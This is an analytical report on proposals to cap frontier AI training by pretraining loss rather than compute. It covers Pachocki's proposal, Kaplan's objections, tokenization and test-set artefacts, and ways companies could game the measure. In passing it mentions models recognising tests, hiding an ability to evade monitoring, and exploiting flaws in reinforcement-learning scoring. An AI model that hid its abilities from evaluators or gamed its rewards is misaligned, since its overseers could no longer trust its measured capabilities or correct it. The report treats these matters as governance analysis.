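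The two explanations answer partly different questions. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers faster, then neither the added compute nor the added speed would have happened without AI, and METR's 80% may be a fair description. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government deciding what to regulate, because it suggests that limiting research compute would slow progress even if AI kept getting better at research.

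How much it would slow progress depends on how far labour can replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which it becomes steadily harder to do without more compute. The table compares that formula, with labour and compute weighted equally, to Cotra's square root, and holds research compute fixed in both.

| Research labour | Pace of progress, square root | Pace of progress, Forethought's formula |
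|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 times |

The formulas give nearly the same result for a tenfold increase in labour, which is about Cotra's estimate for Anthropic, so METR's results can't show which formula is right. The formulas' results would differ widely if AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold.

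### The compute behind past innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, measured how much compute earlier improvements in recipes had needed. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used by the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

Many of the innovations needed very little compute. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 25% of its top speed could do in less than two days. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing them could still require many chips at once. Half of the innovations would have been possible with a limit of eight H100s, or of the compute used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that export controls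 on chips are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in recipes, which is consistent with Chinese models being only slightly behind.

But the figures cover only published papers and only pretraining, and they leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. A large stock of chips probably helps most with the failed experiments, since it lets researchers try many ideas at once without knowing which will work. One Anthropic employee quoted by Tadepalli said they were limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

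Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training, the compute used for experiments also grew, by about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Reinforcement learning may already be as demanding as the trend suggests, since Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find and test the ScaleRL recipe. A site like Horinger could still supply that many chip-hours in about five hours, so compute is more likely to limit how many such projects a developer can run than whether it can run one.

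## Pretraining loss as a proposed replacement

A training run's compute and a company's chip stock don't show how good the company's recipes are. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss instead, and using it to set limits that AI companies would agree not to cross. Loss is an average error rather than a total, and both better recipes and more compute lower it. Twelve days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that loss is a good research tool but would make a poor limit by itself, because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning.

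### Calculating a loss

Suppose the test text contains the line of code `total = price * quantity`. A model reads `total` and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It then reads the actual next token and predicts the one after that. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

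| Right token | Model A's probability | −ln | Model B's probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `=` | 95% | 0.05 | 97% | 0.03 |
| `price` | 10% | 2.30 | 15% | 1.90 |
| `*` | 60% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.43 |
| `quantity` | 50% | 0.69 | 55% | 0.60 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.89 | | 0.74 |

Two thirds of model B's advantage comes from `price`, the hardest token to guess. The programming language's grammar makes an equals sign likely, but predicting `price` depends on knowing what the program is for.

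The same probabilities determine how far a computer can compress the text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store if whoever unpacks the file has the same model. The rest of the line after `total` would take 5.1 bits with model A and 4.3 with model B, compared with 152 as ordinary text at one byte per character.

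### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI make use of intelligence that comes from one process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence, whether people or AI systems do the research. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2.

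Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), expects "further transformative capabilities" once losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects current ways of auditing AI behaviour to become less reliable, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He therefore proposes that developers commit to a first limit and cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs check the reasoning that a model writes out.

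His evidence is OpenAI's own record. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019 and, since GPT-3.5, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. Private code makes a good test because a model may have memorised public text, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting anything new. In a conversation quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, the team behind that model called the company's monorepo (a single repository for all its code) "a very good held out" and joked that a model is its "monorepo loss".

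The table shows the main points in OpenAI's series, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the window that Pachocki expects to matter next. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
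| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Further transformative abilities expected | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The typical probability was only seven percentage points higher for a model that could do original mathematics than for one that could not. Small differences in loss can therefore matter a great deal, but the series is a weak basis for predicting which abilities will appear at which loss, because it comes from one company and Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

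Pachocki also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. This supports his view that pretraining supplies something longer reasoning cannot replace. It also means that loss cannot measure what longer reasoning adds.

### A much steeper fall in 2026

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the window of 0.68–0.70 would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

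The factor of seven depends heavily on where the series starts. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, as much as the slow line falls in more than three and a half years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A fit that began with GPT-4 would therefore give a much lower early rate and a much larger ratio. The steep line covers only about nine months, so one unusually good or bad model could change its slope considerably.

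Part of the fall may be OpenAI returning to a loss it had already reached. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models before it, but OpenAI then built GPT-5 with less training compute. In 2026 GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, released more than a year earlier. If OpenAI has since returned to larger pretraining runs, some of the acceleration reflects its decision to use more compute. Better training recipes or a larger share of code in the training data could also have lowered the loss. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better recipes.

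Benchmark scores have not accelerated nearly as much. The ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Seven times that rate would be almost 100 points a year, or five times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The ECI frontier's clearest acceleration also came earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dates it to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was barely changing.

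The two records are compatible if pretraining contributed little to the growth in capability during those years. Suppose it supplied 2 of the 14 points a year and everything else supplied 12. If pretraining then improved seven times as fast, and a given reduction in loss still added the same number of points, it would supply 14. The total would rise to 26, a little less than double. A sevenfold acceleration in the reduction of loss could therefore accompany a speed-up in capability of about the size that METR measured at Anthropic.

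A given fall in loss also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of effort, because compute reduces only the part of the loss above a floor. If that part shrinks with compute to the power −0.15, the compute needed to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 with an unchanged recipe depends on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 18 times |
| 0.6 | 66 times |

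### The test text and the tokens

OpenAI acknowledges that its set of held-out code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely. The size of the set matters because losses on single tokens vary widely, from 0.05 to 2.30 in the example above. If they have a standard deviation of 2, the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard error of 0.02, about as large as a year's fall before 2026, while the average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.002. Comparisons between models are more precise, because every model predicts the same tokens and a difficult passage raises all their losses. But a larger set would still be better, since a small one may consist mostly of one kind of program.

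Changes in how a model divides text into tokens are a more serious problem. In the example, suppose a developer's software splits `quantity` into `quant` and `ity`. Model A gives `quant` a probability of 50% and is then almost certain of `ity`, which adds practically nothing to the total error. The total is still 3.56, but the average is now over five tokens instead of four:

3.56 / 4 = 0.89

3.56 / 5 = 0.71

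The model is no better at predicting the line, yet its loss has fallen by more than the difference between models A and B.

OpenAI changed its token vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually divides text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token, so the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some improvement. The change can't explain the steep fall in loss in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

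The distortion could be large when comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Their loss per token is therefore lower, and they would seem closer to a common limit than OpenAI models of equal ability. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. In the example line, the loss is 0.19 per character for both ways of splitting `quantity`.

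Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's, but each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the two curves can therefore be compared, not their levels, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's response.

Ord also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly, and OpenAI may have changed its data mix more than these developers did. Still, companies could share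 one test made of text written after every model's training data ended, so that no model would have trained on it.

### The same loss at different levels of capability

Kaplan's main objection would apply even to a perfect test. Loss measures the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write working programs. He compared the losses of OpenAI and Anthropic models with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the figures that oaoage reports:

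| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while capability rose by 22 points on Epoch AI's scale, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen almost no change. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses, which also supports the common assumption that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o's base model.

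GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. Ranking these models by loss therefore wrongly puts GPT-4.5 first, as would ranking them by training compute.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a fairer test of loss, because neither had the long reasoning training of o1 and o3. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and capability rose by 10 points. This fits Pachocki's claim that a lower loss gives developers a better model to work with. Kaplan agrees that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His examples are evidence against using it to judge finished models, which have had different amounts of later training.

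### What would happen under a limit

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if companies stopped reducing their loss. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of this form:

ECI = constant − slope × loss + 6.9 × years

The loss is the base model's, adjusted for differences in tokens, and time is measured in years from a fixed date to the finished model's release. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average. The best open-weight models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss would continue at 52% of that pace (95% range 35–75%). Two years after companies reached a limit on loss, the best models would score about 14 points higher.

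Ivanov says the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Even for open models, it comes from a period when developers could also improve pretraining. A limit would give them more reason to work on everything else, so Ivanov presents a halving of the pace as the most a limit could achieve.

Kaplan worries that if companies can't lower their loss, they will put that effort into scaling up reinforcement learning, which The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying "may be a more dangerous path". A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score, and a model can sometimes score well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, whereas pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of text. The limit could then lead to models that are harder to monitor, even though it was meant to give people time to learn how to monitor AI.

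His remaining objection is that companies could meet a limit by changing the measured loss instead of the model. oaoage summarises this as adjusting the training setup or the test format. The limit would forbid a loss that is too low, so a company close to it would want its model to look worse than it is. For example, showing the model less of a program before each prediction would usually raise the loss.

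A developer could also build the error into the model. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could be as capable as any other model. A subtler version would be harder to notice. Suppose a developer trains a model to give one token in every hundred a thousandth of the probability it should have:

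ln(1,000) / 100 ≈ 0.07

A model with a true loss of 0.69, inside Pachocki's window, would then have a measured loss of 0.76. If the affected tokens reflected matters of style, such as how programmers lay out their comments, the model would be about as useful as before, and later training could remove the fault.

Goodhart's law is the economists' rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. OpenAI's past pretraining losses are fairly trustworthy in this respect, because the company used them to guide its own research and had nothing to gain from distorting them. Companies would have a reason to distort future losses if those losses determined whether they had to stop.

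### Loss, compute and other measures

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than these objections suggest. Both published data that their companies had kept secret, and both want developers to hold back if they can't oversee what they are building. Pachocki's proposal bases the limits on loss "and other measurements", though he also wants one key measure that companies can track together. Kaplan thinks no single measure would be enough.

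oaoage reports that Kaplan wants to follow overall capability, the ability of models to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share such data with OpenAI and other companies. These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is, but harder to obtain. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic already depend on disputed assumptions about research compute. A model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability during a test. Kaplan concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

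Loss still has an important advantage over training compute. When a developer finds a better pretraining recipe, reaching a given loss takes less compute, but that loss still represents the same quality of prediction. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP fell below the compute thresholds in California and New York, while a limit on loss would apply to a model regardless of how efficiently it was trained. An employee of METR, speaking personally in comments quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, called loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

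It is less clear that a limit on loss would slow progress more than a limit on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better recipes supplied about half of the growth in capability. That half could continue under a limit on compute. By Ivanov's estimate, almost the same share could continue under a limit on loss. Both figures are too uncertain to settle the comparison. If Kaplan is right that recipes have contributed most of the recent growth, a limit on compute would leave more than half of it unaffected.

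Compute is easier for outsiders to check than pretraining loss. Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite images, but they can't see a company's private code or run its unreleased models. The Rupture Brief notes that neither Pachocki's essay nor a later one by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman mentions outside checks. Kaplan's reply does raise them, in the form of evaluators who work inside the companies. Such an evaluator could measure every company's models on the same private text, calculate the error per character, and look for models that do suspiciously badly on a few kinds of token.
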